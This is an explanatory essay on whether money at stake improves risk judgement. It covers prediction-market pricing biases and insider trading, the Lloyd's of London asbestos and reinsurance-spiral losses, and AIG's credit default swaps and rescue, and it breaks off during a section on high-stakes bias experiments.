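Suppose a contract on some disaster in the next ten years trades at 3 cents, and a trader knows the true chance is 1%. The trader can bet against the error by buying No for 97 cents. The expected payout is 99 cents, a gain of about 2%, or 0.2% a year over ten years. A safe bond paying 4% a year would turn the same 97 cents into $1.44.

The trader would do better to leave the price alone. The lowest price at which selling beats the bond depends on how long the trader has to wait:

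| Time until the contract resolves | Price above which selling beats a 4% bond |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 cents |
| 6 months | 2.9 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents |
| 10 years | 33 cents |

A ten-year contract could therefore overstate a 1% risk thirtyfold, and an informed trader who planned to hold to the end would still have no reason to bet against it. The trader might sell early if the price fell, but that would depend on other people correcting it.

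Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on deposits, as some do. With 4% interest, the trader in the example would expect to end up about 2 cents ahead of the bond, in return for a 1% chance of losing 97 cents. A 2% chance that the exchange itself would fail and take the deposit with it would cancel that gain. (A market on human extinction has a further problem, since nobody would be left to collect.)

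Long-dated markets also attract few of the casual bettors whose losses would reward informed traders. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) argues that savers avoid these markets because one trader's gain is another's loss, and that gamblers want quick results. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer and £227,421 on a minor match already under way in Naples.

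Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Page and Clemen that found the favourite-longshot bias on Intrade in contracts far from their closing date but no significant bias near it. This is what one would expect if waiting costs caused the bias. But waiting costs can't explain the bias on Kalshi, which was about as strong on the closing day as ten days earlier.

Kalshi's lowest price is 1 cent, so a contract on a one-in-a-thousand event can't trade at less than ten times its true value. Markets can also price unlikely events too low. Asterisk describes a Kalshi contract on whether German Covid cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December 2021. It traded at 3 cents a week before the Omicron variant hit, and cases did exceed that number. One such miss proves little, but these Covid markets were small, attracting only about $8,000 each.

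### Traders who move prices or outcomes on purpose

A campaign might buy contracts on its own candidate to make them look like the favourite. If the true chance is 40%, it can push the price to 50 cents only by buying from everyone willing to sell below that, and on 100,000 contracts bought at an average of 45 cents it would expect to lose $5,000. Informed traders would expect to gain what the campaign loses, so they have an incentive to sell, which pushes the price back down. They will correct the price only if doing so earns more than their other investments. In the ten-year example, a manipulator could keep the price of a 1% risk at 20 cents and informed traders would still prefer the bond.

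Traders can also interfere with the outcome or the way the exchange determines it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which Polymarket was to settle using maps from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Hours before the deadline, the institute's map wrongly showed the town as captured. Polymarket paid out on Yes, the false advance disappeared from the map, and the institute fired a staff member. The head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase also once ended an earnings call by reciting, apparently as a joke, words that people had bet he would say.

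### Insider trading

Insiders make prices more accurate at the expense of whoever trades with them. Twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, a large Polymarket bet raised the price of contracts on the eventual winner, María Corina Machado, from 4 cents to 73. The trader reportedly found a draft of the announcement on a non-public part of the Nobel website. The bet made Polymarket's forecast more accurate that evening, but traders who had sold the contracts at a few cents lost nearly a dollar on each.

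Makers lose money to insiders and would normally respond by quoting worse prices. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found more informed trading in markets about a single company or person than in broader ones. Yet in the narrower markets the gap between buying and selling prices was only modestly wider, and makers earned twice as much per contract. Bartlett argues that ordinary traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly end in No, and that their losses cover what makers lose to insiders.

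Insider trading can also cause harm outside the market when the information is secret. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined longshot bets on military events, defined as bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. If the prices were calibrated, at most 35% should have won, but 52% did. Several of those bets may have been on the same operation, which makes this weaker evidence than if the events had been unrelated. The group's later report, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), identified 152 suspicious accounts in these markets and found that professional traders and automated accounts appear to copy the likely insiders, which could alert an enemy to an attack before it begins.

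Insiders probably don't make most of the money on Polymarket. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts in detail and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winnings. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited for less patient traders to accept them.

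## Asbestos claims and the losses at Lloyd's of London

Lloyd's of London lost about £8bn between 1988 and 1992, even though the private investors who backed its insurance, called Names, had pledged everything they owned to pay claims. Names could lose far more than a prediction-market trader, who risks only the money staked, so the Lloyd's losses suggest that a large stake is not enough to produce careful estimates of risk. *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal* (Wilkinson and Hertz, 1998) attributes most of the losses to asbestos and pollution claims on old policies and to a circular trade in reinsurance called the excess-of-loss spiral.

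### Who judged the risks and who paid

Lloyd's is a marketplace in which separate groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance. In the 1980s a professional underwriter chose each syndicate's risks and set its premiums, and a firm called the managing agent ran its affairs. Each investor, called a Name, took a share of the syndicate's profit or loss, with no limit on the loss. Another agent advised Names on which syndicates to join. The Committee of Lloyd's, whose members were mostly market professionals, made the rules.

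The underwriter therefore judged the risk and set the price, while the Names' money was at stake. Many underwriters and agents were Names too, but agents also earned fees and commission on profits, which gave them a reason to want profits early.

Names could do little to check the estimates. *Jaffray & Ors v Society of Lloyd's* (2002), the Court of Appeal's judgment in a fraud case between Lloyd's and some of its Names, quotes a 1981 brochure for applicants that described the agent as "in complete control of the underwriting affairs of his Names". Syndicates took three years to report a result, so the figures applicants saw for the last seven closed years were between four and ten years old.

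### Old policies and new claims

American manufacturers had bought liability cover in London for decades. A policy sold in 1955 covered injuries that happened in 1955, even if the injured person sued 25 years later. Underwriters made money on these policies until the asbestos claims arrived.

Asbestos resists fire, and builders and manufacturers used it in ships, roofs, floor tiles and car brakes. Inhaling it can cause several diseases, including mesothelioma, a cancer that can follow a single brief exposure. Serious illness may not appear for twenty years or more. Irving Selikoff and colleagues published an important study of the danger in 1964, but American workers won few claims until 1973, when a federal appeals court made manufacturers strictly liable. By 1980 workers had filed fewer than 1,000 claims in federal courts. There were about 100,000 claims by 1988 and about 450,000 by 2000.

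Courts also had to decide which year's policy covered a disease that took decades to develop. A shipyard worker, for example, might have inhaled asbestos from 1950 to 1959 and fallen ill in 1978. If the injury happened when the worker breathed in the fibres, the manufacturer could claim on its ten annual policies from the 1950s, but if it happened when the illness appeared, only the 1978 policy applied. In 1981 an appeals court in Washington ruled that the exposure, the years of hidden disease and the appearance of illness all counted as injury, which would make all 29 policies from 1950 to 1978 apply. Other courts disagreed, and the Supreme Court declined to settle the question.

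London's share of the cost depended heavily on the answer. In January 1982 Edward Nelson, an underwriter who had chaired the market's Asbestos Working Party, told the syndicates' auditors that the 15,000 claims received so far would cost about $2bn, or $135,000 each. London insurers would owe 40% of that, about $810m, if the date of exposure counted, but 10%, about $200m, if the date of illness did. Nelson expected about 25,000 claims in total by the middle or end of the decade, and thought the insurer Prudential's estimate of two million was far too high. The number had already reached about 25,000 by December 1982.

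### Reinsurance to close

Each year of a syndicate was legally a separate venture, which its members normally closed after three years by buying unlimited reinsurance from the syndicate's next year. This "reinsurance to close" let them take their profit and leave. The next year's members received a premium that was supposed to cover every outstanding claim, including those not yet made. The same underwriter usually acted for both sides.

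Suppose a syndicate's policies from the 1950s will eventually cost £40m in asbestos claims. The Names in its 1979 year hold £13m to pay for them. Their underwriter expects claims of only £10m, so they pay £10m to the 1980 year and share out the other £3m.

| Year | Money held at the start | Claims paid | Passed to the next year | Result for each Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | £13m | None | £10m | £30,000 profit |
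| 1980 | £10m | £2m | £8m | No profit or loss |
| 1981 | £8m | £3m | £8m | £30,000 loss |
| 1982 | £8m | £35m | Nothing | £270,000 loss |

When the 1982 year is due to close, the underwriter can no longer estimate future claims. The year has to stay open, and its members pay the claims as they arrive. Someone who joined in 1982 loses £270,000 on policies that other people sold in the 1950s, while someone who left after 1979 keeps a £30,000 profit. If the estimate had been correct, each member of the 1979 year would have lost the £270,000 instead. Wilkinson and Hertz explain that the original Names remained legally liable to policyholders but would have to pay only if the later Names could not.

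An error in the premium did little harm while a syndicate's membership stayed much the same, because the Names were mostly paying themselves, but it mattered much more once many new members joined.

Syndicates' reserves were far too low. Jim Ayliffe, a specialist in asbestos claims, wrote in March 1980 that the recommended reserves covered only known cases, and that allowing for about four more years of claims would make them very large. In 1982 Nelson suggested that syndicates reserve for known claims on their direct business plus 30%. On 15,000 claims, that margin would have covered another 4,500, or about 11 months of new claims at the rate of roughly 400 a month. Lloyd's audit committee declined to set a figure and left the decision to each underwriter.

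The underwriters' methods worked better for familiar risks. In 1974 one large syndicate expected to pay about $35m on its policies from 1969 and earlier, but within about four years the projection had risen to $90m. Its underwriter, Ralph Rokeby-Johnson, later told an inquiry that asbestos was to blame, and said the original figure was about right without it.

Investment income made the liability business look healthier than it was. In the 1980 accounts, Lloyd's syndicates lost £118.8m on general liability underwriting but earned £114.2m by investing the money they held. The longer claims took to arrive, the more a syndicate could earn on premiums that would prove too small to cover them.

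### The excess-of-loss spiral

The spiral involved losses from storms and accidents, not slow diseases. An excess-of-loss policy pays the part of an insurer's loss above an agreed amount, up to a limit. Insurers spread their risk when they buy this cover from distant companies, but in the 1980s Lloyd's syndicates and other London insurers mostly bought it from one another.

Bain, in *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market*, quotes an example in which insurers A and B each bear the first $1m of any loss and reinsure the next $9m with the other. A then pays a $3m claim from a customer. It bears $1m and claims $2m from B. B bears $1m and claims the other $1m from A. A has already borne its $1m, so it claims the whole amount back from B. The same $1m circulates until A has used up its $9m of cover. By then the $3m loss has generated $20m of payments and cost A $2m and B $1m.

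After an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, claims reached about ten times the insured loss. Lloyd's bore 55% of that loss and 36% of the loss from Hurricane Hugo a year later. An independent estimate had put Lloyd's likely share of the losses from a major American storm in 1984 at only 15%.

Underwriters normally charge less for cover that begins at a higher level of loss, because claims are less likely to reach it. In a spiral, a loss can climb through layer after layer until somebody's cover runs out. In Bain's model of 200 insurers sharing the risk of an oil rig, damage of $300m produces total claims of $600m, but damage of $301m produces just over $1,300m. An underwriter could therefore estimate the chance of an accident correctly but badly misjudge the syndicate's own loss, because that loss depended on contracts between other insurers that the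 underwriter could not see.

Some underwriters regarded the higher layers as "virtually risk-free", much as AIG later regarded the credit protection it sold. Others understood the spiral and profited by selling cover on the lower layers and buying underpriced cover on the upper ones. The losses then fell mainly on the syndicates that had bought too little cover.

Bad luck added to the losses. The actuary Harold Clarke calculated that the chance of a year with catastrophes at least as costly as those of 1987 was 1 in 3. The chance was 1 in 20 for 1988, 1 in 125 for 1989 and 1 in 47 for 1990. Three such unlikely years in a row suggest that the calculation may also have understated the danger.

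Even so, Names did not find out quickly. Each circuit of claims took at least two or three months to settle. In October 1988 the underwriter Stephen Merrett told the Committee that some syndicates had used up their reinsurance for three successive years and that their Names did not know.

### The 1996 settlement and Equitas

The research firm Chatset estimated that certain syndicates lost about £3.5bn on spiral business between 1989 and 1992. If that is right, about £4.5bn of the £8bn of losses came from asbestos, pollution and other business.

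There seems to be no reliable count of the Names who were ruined. Eisenhammer's *Equitas day* reports that Lloyd's had 34,000 Names in 1988 and just over 12,000 active ones by the mid-1990s. That fall does not show how many were ruined, because some Names left without losing everything and others stayed despite heavy losses. The Independent's *The cost of peace at Lloyd's* reported that many Names risked losing their homes. An official panel found in 1993 that 26,000 Names belonged to underwriting years that remained open and had asbestos or pollution liabilities. Its chairman wrote that 15,000 to 17,000 were suing agents and underwriters.

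In 1996 Lloyd's offered its Names a settlement worth £3.2bn if they gave up all claims over 1992 and earlier years. About £1.1bn of this came from the agents, their insurers and the auditors whom Names had been suing. Almost 95% of Names accepted.

Lloyd's also moved nearly all the old liabilities to a new reinsurer, Equitas, for a premium of £14.7bn. Actuaries and accountants had spent about three years and more than £100m estimating what the claims would cost. The transfer resembled a final reinsurance to close, except that no new Names backed Equitas. If Equitas ran short of money, policyholders could still pursue the original Names, including some who had sold policies in the 1960s.

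Even this estimate proved too low. Equitas (2001) reported that it had raised its reserves since 1996, that its balance sheet had weakened over the past year, and that asbestos had made the uncertainties it faced "greater than ever". In 2007 Berkshire Hathaway, the reinsurer that writes less business when prices are poor, took on Equitas' claims up to a limit. According to Equitas, a High Court order in 2009 ended the Names' liability under UK law.

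### Concealment or honest error

Some Names refused the settlement and accused Lloyd's of fraud. They alleged that insiders had known the scale of the asbestos claims and kept quiet so that new members would share the cost, a policy the Names called "recruit to dilute".

The documents gave them reasons for suspicion. In June 1979 American lawyers advising the underwriters said that nobody could estimate the number of future claims, and cited a National Cancer Institute forecast of more than two million deaths. In September 1980 Charles Skey, a member of the Committee, wrote that if the courts used the date of exposure to decide which policies applied, it might be "impossible ever to close our books with any certainty". An appeals court did so about five months later.

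In February 1982 six accountancy firms, which did more than four-fifths of syndicate audits, wrote to Lloyd's about "the impossibility of determining the liability" for asbestos and asked for instructions. Two days earlier, a Lloyd's official had arranged for committees to discuss whether to warn new Names about particular syndicates. Syndicates still went on closing their accounts. In 1985 the chairman, Peter Miller, told members that it was a good time to join.

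But some insiders staked a lot of money on there being no disaster. Between 1974 and 1982 Merrett and two other well-known underwriters sold cover for the old liabilities of other syndicates, and several of the syndicates involved lost large sums. The underwriters would hardly have done this if they had known what was coming. The sellers may have suffered from the winner's curse, since the syndicates that bought the cover probably knew more about their own old policies. This difference in knowledge aroused suspicions of insider dealing, but investigators appointed by Lloyd's found no case to answer, and a law firm's later inquiry reached the same conclusion. Keith Rayment, who joined the working party and knew asbestos claims exceptionally well, was a Name from 1980 to 1990.

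Lloyd's also published some warnings. In the annual report issued in 1987, the chairman wrote that general liability business accounted for 12% of premiums and almost all the losses.

In 1993 a panel of three lawyers concluded that either every syndicate with long-tail American liabilities had been negligent in 1982 or the accusation relied on hindsight. The panel thought hindsight more likely, but found the closing of accounts from 1985 onwards harder to defend. A court later found that Merrett's syndicate should not have closed its 1982 year.

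Mr Justice Cresswell rejected the fraud claim in November 2000 but severely criticised several Lloyd's executives (Insurance Journal, 2001). He also rejected the allegation about recruitment, and the Names did not pursue the wider conspiracy theory on appeal. A witness claimed that Rokeby-Johnson said at a 1973 golf match that asbestos would change the wealth of nations, but the judge found the witness unreliable.

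The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in July 2002, but it agreed with the Names that the brochures had told applicants that a rigorous audit system produced reasonable estimates of outstanding claims, and that this was untrue. The Names lost because they had not proved that anyone at the centre of Lloyd's knew it was untrue or was reckless about it. The judges expressed "great anxiety" that new Names had continued to join badly affected syndicates. They found no sign that anyone at the centre had considered warning them between 1983 and 1988.

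This ruling does not show that Lloyd's was candid. Earlier decisions had established that Lloyd's owed its Names no duty of care, so the court considered only deceit. Deceit requires a false statement, not just silence about a danger, and has to be proved to a high standard.

The evidence points more to an honest mistake that people found convenient to prolong than to a plot. The auditors asked Lloyd's for instructions, Lloyd's left the estimates to the underwriters, and the underwriters closed their accounts with the auditors' approval. Each group could believe that another was responsible for the estimates, and the Names, who had the most to lose, had no part in the discussion.

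### Asbestos estimates since the settlement

American insurers are a useful comparison because they paid claims from their own capital and could not pass old claims to new Names. Their estimated asbestos costs kept rising too. In December 2012 the rating agency AM Best raised its estimate of their eventual asbestos losses by $10bn to $85bn (Claims Journal's *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B* (2012)). Four years later it raised the figure to $100bn (Insurance Journal, 2016). The estimate had risen by a third in four years, from $75bn, more than 40 years after the 1973 ruling on strict liability. AM Best blamed changing legal tactics, better treatment and earlier diagnosis.

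American insurers were paying about $2.5bn a year on asbestos claims and recognising about $2bn a year in new losses. They recognised the cost in stages, as Lloyd's had. Lloyd's separated the people who judged the risks from those who bore the losses. This helps explain who paid and why nobody warned them, but it probably doesn't explain most of the error in the original estimates.

From the mid-1980s, liability insurers largely excluded asbestos from new policies, as they have since done with some other risks they could not price. The exclusions stopped new policies from adding to insurers' exposure, but they remained liable under the policies they had already sold.

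AM Best has not raised its estimate of asbestos losses since 2016. Its *Best's Special Report*, published in December 2025, puts the industry's remaining asbestos reserves at $14.5bn. At the current rate of payment, insurers would use up their reserves for asbestos and environmental claims in about eight years. But they recognised $1.5bn of new asbestos losses in 2024, 37% more than the year before and the most in five years.

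## AIG's credit default swaps

Unlike Lloyd's underwriters, who committed other people's money, the American insurer AIG backed the credit protection it sold with its own capital. Claims at Lloyd's took decades to arrive, but AIG needed a government rescue less than 14 months after the first large demand for cash. Many of the AIG managers who sold the protection also had much of their pay tied up in the business.

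### How the top layer came to look riskless

A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the buyer's loss if the bond defaults. If a $100m bond defaults and is then worth $40m, the seller owes $60m.

AIG's most damaging swaps covered collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank creates a CDO by pooling many bonds, often ones that pass on homeowners' mortgage payments, and dividing the claims on the pool into layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the next only when the one below it is worth nothing. The super-senior tranche is the top layer, and sits above a tranche that already has the highest credit rating, AAA. On average, the pools with subprime mortgages in them (loans to borrowers with poor credit records) had to lose 32% before AIG paid anything. The layers of a $1bn pool might look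 like this:

| Tranche | Size | Losses the pool can suffer before the tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Super-senior | $680m | $320m |
| AAA | $120m | $200m |
| A and BBB | $140m | $60m |
| Lowest | $60m | None |

If investors recovered half the value of every bond that defaulted, 64% of the bonds would have to default before AIG owed a dollar.

That protection depends on the bonds not failing together. Suppose the pool holds 100 equal bonds, each with a 10% chance of becoming worthless, and AIG pays if at least 33 fail. The chance that AIG pays is less than one in a billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the bonds all fail or survive together.

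Many of the bonds were themselves slices of other pools. A BBB bond might absorb a mortgage pool's losses between 5% and 8%. Such a bond is unharmed if the mortgages lose 5%, but loses two-thirds of its value if they lose 7%. A $1bn CDO made entirely of these bonds would then lose $667m, and AIG would owe $347m, about half the value of the "riskless" layer it insured.

### The size and price of the business

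AIG Financial Products, a unit with offices in Connecticut and London, sold the swaps. At the end of 2007 they covered $527bn of debt, according to *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015). European banks had bought most of the protection on $379bn of corporate loans and prime mortgages, because it let them hold less capital. Another $70bn covered other corporate debt. The remaining $78bn covered "multi-sector" CDOs, which held several kinds of debt but consisted largely of mortgage bonds, many of them subprime.

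AIG earned about 0.12% of the insured amount a year, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the official American report on the crisis. On $78bn, that is about $94m a year. AIG set aside no money for losses on the swaps. Its $96bn of shareholders' equity had to cover any such losses, as well as losses on $1.06 trillion of other assets. McDonald and Paulson calculate that AIG had $11 of assets for every dollar of equity on its published accounts, or $16 if the insured debt is included.

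The fee was generous if AIG's own estimate of the risk was right. The unit believed with 99.85% confidence that it would never pay a claim. If the other 0.15% of outcomes would have cost it 40% of the insured amount, the expected loss on $1bn of cover was $600,000 over the life of the swap. Fees over 4.2 years, the average life of these CDOs, came to about $5m, or around eight times the expected loss. That is a far larger multiple than catastrophe bond investors usually receive.

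### What the model measured

Gary Gorton, a finance professor who worked as a consultant to the unit, designed the model behind this confidence. He explained it at an investor meeting on 5 December 2007, the transcript of which appears in *AIG/Goldman Sachs Collateral Call Timeline* (2010), a collection of documents from the Commission's staff. The model simulated how the bonds' credit ratings might change over the life of a CDO. Gorton used only the rating agencies' ranking of the bonds and set the level of risk himself, so that the average simulated outcome was slightly worse than the worst American recession since the Second World War. AIG then insured only losses in the far tail of the simulated outcomes. AIG also assumed that the CDO's manager would pick the worst bonds the contract allowed.

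These were cautious assumptions, but they started from post-war experience. Gorton compared the model's predictions with what had happened to subprime bonds in the BA category, which is below investment grade:

| Year of issue | Downgrades the model predicted | Bonds Moody's had downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 40% to 47% | 18.9% |
| 2006 | 32% to 40% | 93.7% |

AIG had seen part of this coming. In 2005 the unit's head trader became worried about lending standards, and at the end of the year the unit decided to stop insuring new CDOs that contained subprime mortgages. It still completed deals that were under way, and some CDO managers could replace old mortgages with new ones. By late 2007, 5.3% of the bonds in the insured pools dated from 2006 or 2007.

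The model estimated whether AIG would eventually have to pay for defaults. Gorton told investors that it was not a pricing model. But AIG's contracts could also require it to hand over cash, called collateral, when the market price of an insured CDO fell or when a rating agency downgraded AIG or the CDO. AIG would get the money back if the CDO recovered, but it had to find the cash in the meantime. The unit did not choose a model for estimating market values until September 2007, after the first demands for collateral had arrived.

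Collateral terms varied by customer. Most of Goldman Sachs' contracts required collateral once a CDO had lost 4% of its value, while the French bank Société Générale's allowed a fall of 8%. Both allowances depended on AIG's credit rating. In September 2007 Société Générale asked for collateral on a $422m deal, using a price of 82.5 cents on the dollar. At that price the fall was 17.5%, so after the 8% allowance AIG owed 9.5% of $422m, or $40m. AIG's trader replied that the right price was 96.5 cents, at which AIG would have owed nothing, and offered to settle at 87.5, or about $20m. If a downgrade had removed the 8% allowance, the bank could have claimed $74m at its price.

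### The demands for cash

Goldman made the first large demand on 27 July 2007, for $1.8bn. It cut this to $1.2bn a few days later, and AIG posted $450m on 10 August while disputing the rest. By the end of the year AIG had posted $2.7bn, 89% of it to Goldman, which had bought only about 27% of the multi-sector cover.

Few of the CDOs ever traded, so both sides could defend very different prices. In November 2007 Goldman valued one of them, Duke Funding, at 70 cents on the dollar, while Merrill Lynch valued it at 85 and AIG, using its model, at 99.81. Other banks' estimates were usually higher than Goldman's, which encouraged AIG to treat Goldman as the outlier. But an AIG executive, Andrew Forster, noticed that Merrill's average price on riskier deals was 90 in the valuations it sent and about 81 in its own demands for collateral. The two averages may have covered different deals, but the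 gap suggests that Merrill gave lower prices when its own money was at stake.

Goldman had reasons both to see the danger sooner and to exaggerate it. In December 2006 its executives decided to reduce its subprime exposure, and its chief financial officer expected the market to enter "what is likely to be even greater distress". In the third quarter of 2007 its bets against mortgages earned more than it lost on subprime and similar loans. Lower CDO prices brought it collateral from AIG, and Forster had heard rumours that Goldman was marking down assets to hurt competitors. Goldman attributes its low prices to strict accounting, and says it covered the gap between what AIG owed and what AIG had paid. It bought swaps that would pay if AIG defaulted, holding $100m of this protection on the day of its first demand and $3.2bn by the end of May 2008. These purchases are better evidence of what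 Goldman believed about AIG than its CDO prices are, because Goldman had to pay for the swaps.

AIG's traders also had a reason to avoid finding out the market price. On 30 July 2007 Forster told a colleague that he did not want to buy similar bonds at 90 cents, partly because the purchase would give accountants a price for AIG's whole book. He said that not having to lower AIG's valuations "saves us having this enormous mark to market".

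At the December investor meeting the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, estimated that the swaps had lost $1.5bn in market value. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *AIG Statement Summary* (2010) reports that one calculation behind this figure included adjustments that AIG had not disclosed to investors. According to the report, the estimate would have been $5.9bn without them. In February 2008 AIG's auditors rejected the larger adjustment, and AIG reported a loss on its swaps of $11.5bn for 2007, $11.1bn of it in the fourth quarter. Cassano said he had told AIG's executives and auditors about the adjustment, and several documents support his account.

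The demands grew throughout 2008:

| Date | Collateral demanded | Collateral AIG had posted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8bn | $13.2bn |
| 31 August | $22.2bn | $17.5bn |
| 12 September | $23.4bn | $18.9bn |
| 15 September | $32.0bn | $19.6bn |
| 16 September | $33.9bn | $22.4bn |

The jump between 12 and 15 September came over a single weekend. On the Monday, Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and all three big rating agencies downgraded AIG. Société Générale's demand alone rose by $5.5bn.

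Another part of AIG was running out of cash. Its life insurers had lent out bonds in return for cash deposits, which borrowers could soon reclaim. AIG had put 65% of that cash into mortgage bonds and other assets sensitive to house prices. Borrowers took back $5.2bn on 15 September alone, and the lending business lost about $21bn in 2008. McDonald and Paulson find that without the rescue, eight of AIG's 11 largest life insurers would have ended the year with negative capital, so the swaps were one of two causes of the collapse.

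### The rescue

On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85bn, and the government received the right to 79.9% of the company. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury eventually authorised a combined $182.3bn of help, according to *Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by GAO, the US government's auditor.

In November 2008 the New York Fed set up a company called Maiden Lane III to buy the CDOs from AIG's customers and cancel the swaps. It paid $29.3bn for securities with a face value of about $62bn, and the customers kept the collateral they had already received, so in total they got roughly the full face value. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which reviewed the rescue for Congress, criticised the government for not making AIG's creditors share any of the loss.

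AIG's customers could probably have survived a loss. If AIG had gone bankrupt on 16 September, they would have kept the $22.4bn in collateral it had posted and pursued the other $11.4bn in court. For each of the six banks with the largest claims, the shortfall was less than 10% of its equity. McDonald and Paulson warn that banks might have responded by selling assets and spread the damage. In the end, AIG's shareholders lost most of their ownership, and taxpayers bore the risk that the loans would fail.

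### Pay, ratings and reserves

Annual bonuses are the most popular explanation for what AIG did. The bonus pool in the London unit that ran the swap business was 30% of new earnings, and each new swap added fees for several years before anyone could know whether it was a mistake. But Cassano (2010) said in *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* that highly paid staff had to put up to 45% of their pay into the unit's own debt. They were repaid over an average of four to six years, if the business could pay. The average multi-sector CDO was due to last about as long, so the deferral was not obviously too short.

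Staff still took home more than half of their pay straight away, and the most they could lose was the deferred part, while AIG could lose billions. This may have made them less careful about a remote disaster. It fits less well with their decision to stop insuring subprime CDOs in 2005, when the business was still profitable and some competitors were expanding. Cassano also testified that he gave up his 2007 bonus and asked AIG to compensate him later if the accounting losses reversed. AIG refused. Someone who knew the swaps were bad would have had little reason to propose that arrangement, although the account is his own. (Economists have also studied whether banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives had more of their own money at stake.)

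AIG's credit rating partly explains how the business grew so large. Customers wanted protection from a seller that would survive a disaster, and AIG had the top rating until 2005. It therefore posted no collateral when it sold a swap. A deposit of even 2% at the start of each swap would have tied up about $10.5bn across the whole book, and head office might then have questioned the business. But McDonald and Paulson note that derivatives dealers rarely asked one another for such deposits before the crisis. The rating also doesn't explain why AIG thought the CDOs were safe, and more than half of its swap sales came after the downgrades of 2005.

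Insurance rules would have required AIG to hold a reserve, but its size would have depended on the estimated risk. Under the earlier assumptions (a 0.15% chance of losing 40%), the expected loss on $78bn of swaps was about $47m, and a reserve of that size would have covered almost none of the collateral. Bond insurers such as MBIA and Ambac operated under insurance rules and still suffered some of the largest losses on CDOs. However, the rules did protect them by forbidding them to pay before actual losses occurred. AIG would have faced far smaller demands for cash under the same rule.

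The unit's swaps with European banks help to separate these causes. The same managers sold this $379bn of protection, with the same credit rating and no reserves, and its market value fell by only 0.1% in 2008. The two groups of swaps performed differently largely because they insured different debt. The European banks had made their loans expecting to keep them, and usually bore the first losses themselves, whereas American mortgage lenders sold many of their loans to the banks that created mortgage bonds. The mortgage bonds also failed together when house prices fell across the country, which is the accumulation risk that the CDOs' diversification was supposed to remove.

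AIG's managers probably just misjudged that risk, as did others with a lot to lose. After AIG stopped selling protection, Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept more of the super-senior tranches of their own CDOs, and all three lost heavily. McDonald and Paulson estimate that real estate made up 24% of AIG's assets, including those it insured, compared with 21% at Citigroup and 32% at Bank of America. AIG also didn't act consistently on what it had learned. While Cassano's unit was withdrawing from subprime in 2005, the managers investing the life insurers' cash began buying mortgage assets faster. Cassano's unit considered hedging its existing swaps but decided against it because it believed the older mortgages were sound.

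### Whether the credit judgement was wrong

Cassano argued in 2010 that the swaps would have produced "few, if any, realized losses" if the government had not cancelled them. On this view, AIG judged the CDOs correctly and was the victim of a panic in which nobody would pay a fair price. The government's results seem to support him. Maiden Lane III repaid its loan in full, and the New York Fed's *Maiden Lane Transactions* puts the Fed's gain at $6.65bn.

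But the Fed made that gain because it bought cheaply. Maiden Lane III paid 47 cents on the dollar, collected $17.1bn in interest and principal, and sold the remaining claims for $22.6bn, mostly in 2012. The total of $39.7bn was 35% more than it had paid, but about $22bn less than the roughly $62bn AIG had guaranteed. That shortfall overstates the eventual loss, because the buyers in 2012 expected further payments.

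McDonald and Paulson therefore looked at the securities themselves. By October 2014, 59% of those in Maiden Lane III had suffered write-downs, which are permanent reductions in what the borrower will repay. The write-downs came to 12% of the original value, and about a third of the principal was still outstanding, so more write-downs could follow. They concluded that Cassano had been wrong to call the assets "money good", meaning certain to pay in full. At a fee of 0.12% a year, it would take a hundred years of premiums to cover a 12% loss.

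This is still much less than investors feared in 2008. A 12% loss on $62bn is about $7.5bn, while AIG's customers were demanding $33.9bn of collateral. Some of the gap probably reflected panic, as Cassano argued, but McDonald and Paulson (2014), in an earlier version of their paper, caution against reading too much into what happened later. Prices in 2008 had to allow for far worse outcomes, which the government's interventions, including the rescue of AIG, helped to prevent.

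Even a perfect forecast of defaults would not have saved AIG, because its contracts required it to post collateral in September 2008 according to that month's CDO prices. If every CDO had eventually paid in full, AIG would have got its collateral back, but only if it had survived that month.

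## Experiments and field studies on whether higher stakes improve judgement

AIG's traders and the racetrack bookmakers both had money at stake, but they differed in so many other ways that we can't tell from their records what the money contributed. Researchers have to vary the stake and keep everything else the same to measure its effect. Economists and psychologists have done this for decades, mostly with small sums. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues raised the reward to more than a month's income in *Cognitive Biases*.

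### A month's income for a right answer

Enke and colleagues recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi and gave them problems that people usually get wrong. In one problem, 1% of 40-year-old women who go for screening have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with the disease and 9.6% of women without it. The students had to estimate the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 without cancer, so the answer is 8 out of 103, or 7.8%. People who ignore how rare the disease is say 80%.

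Another problem showed four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. The students had to turn over only the cards that could test the claim that every even-numbered card is green on the back. If the visible sides are 3, 8, green and brown, the right choice is 8 and brown, but many people choose 8 and green. Other questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

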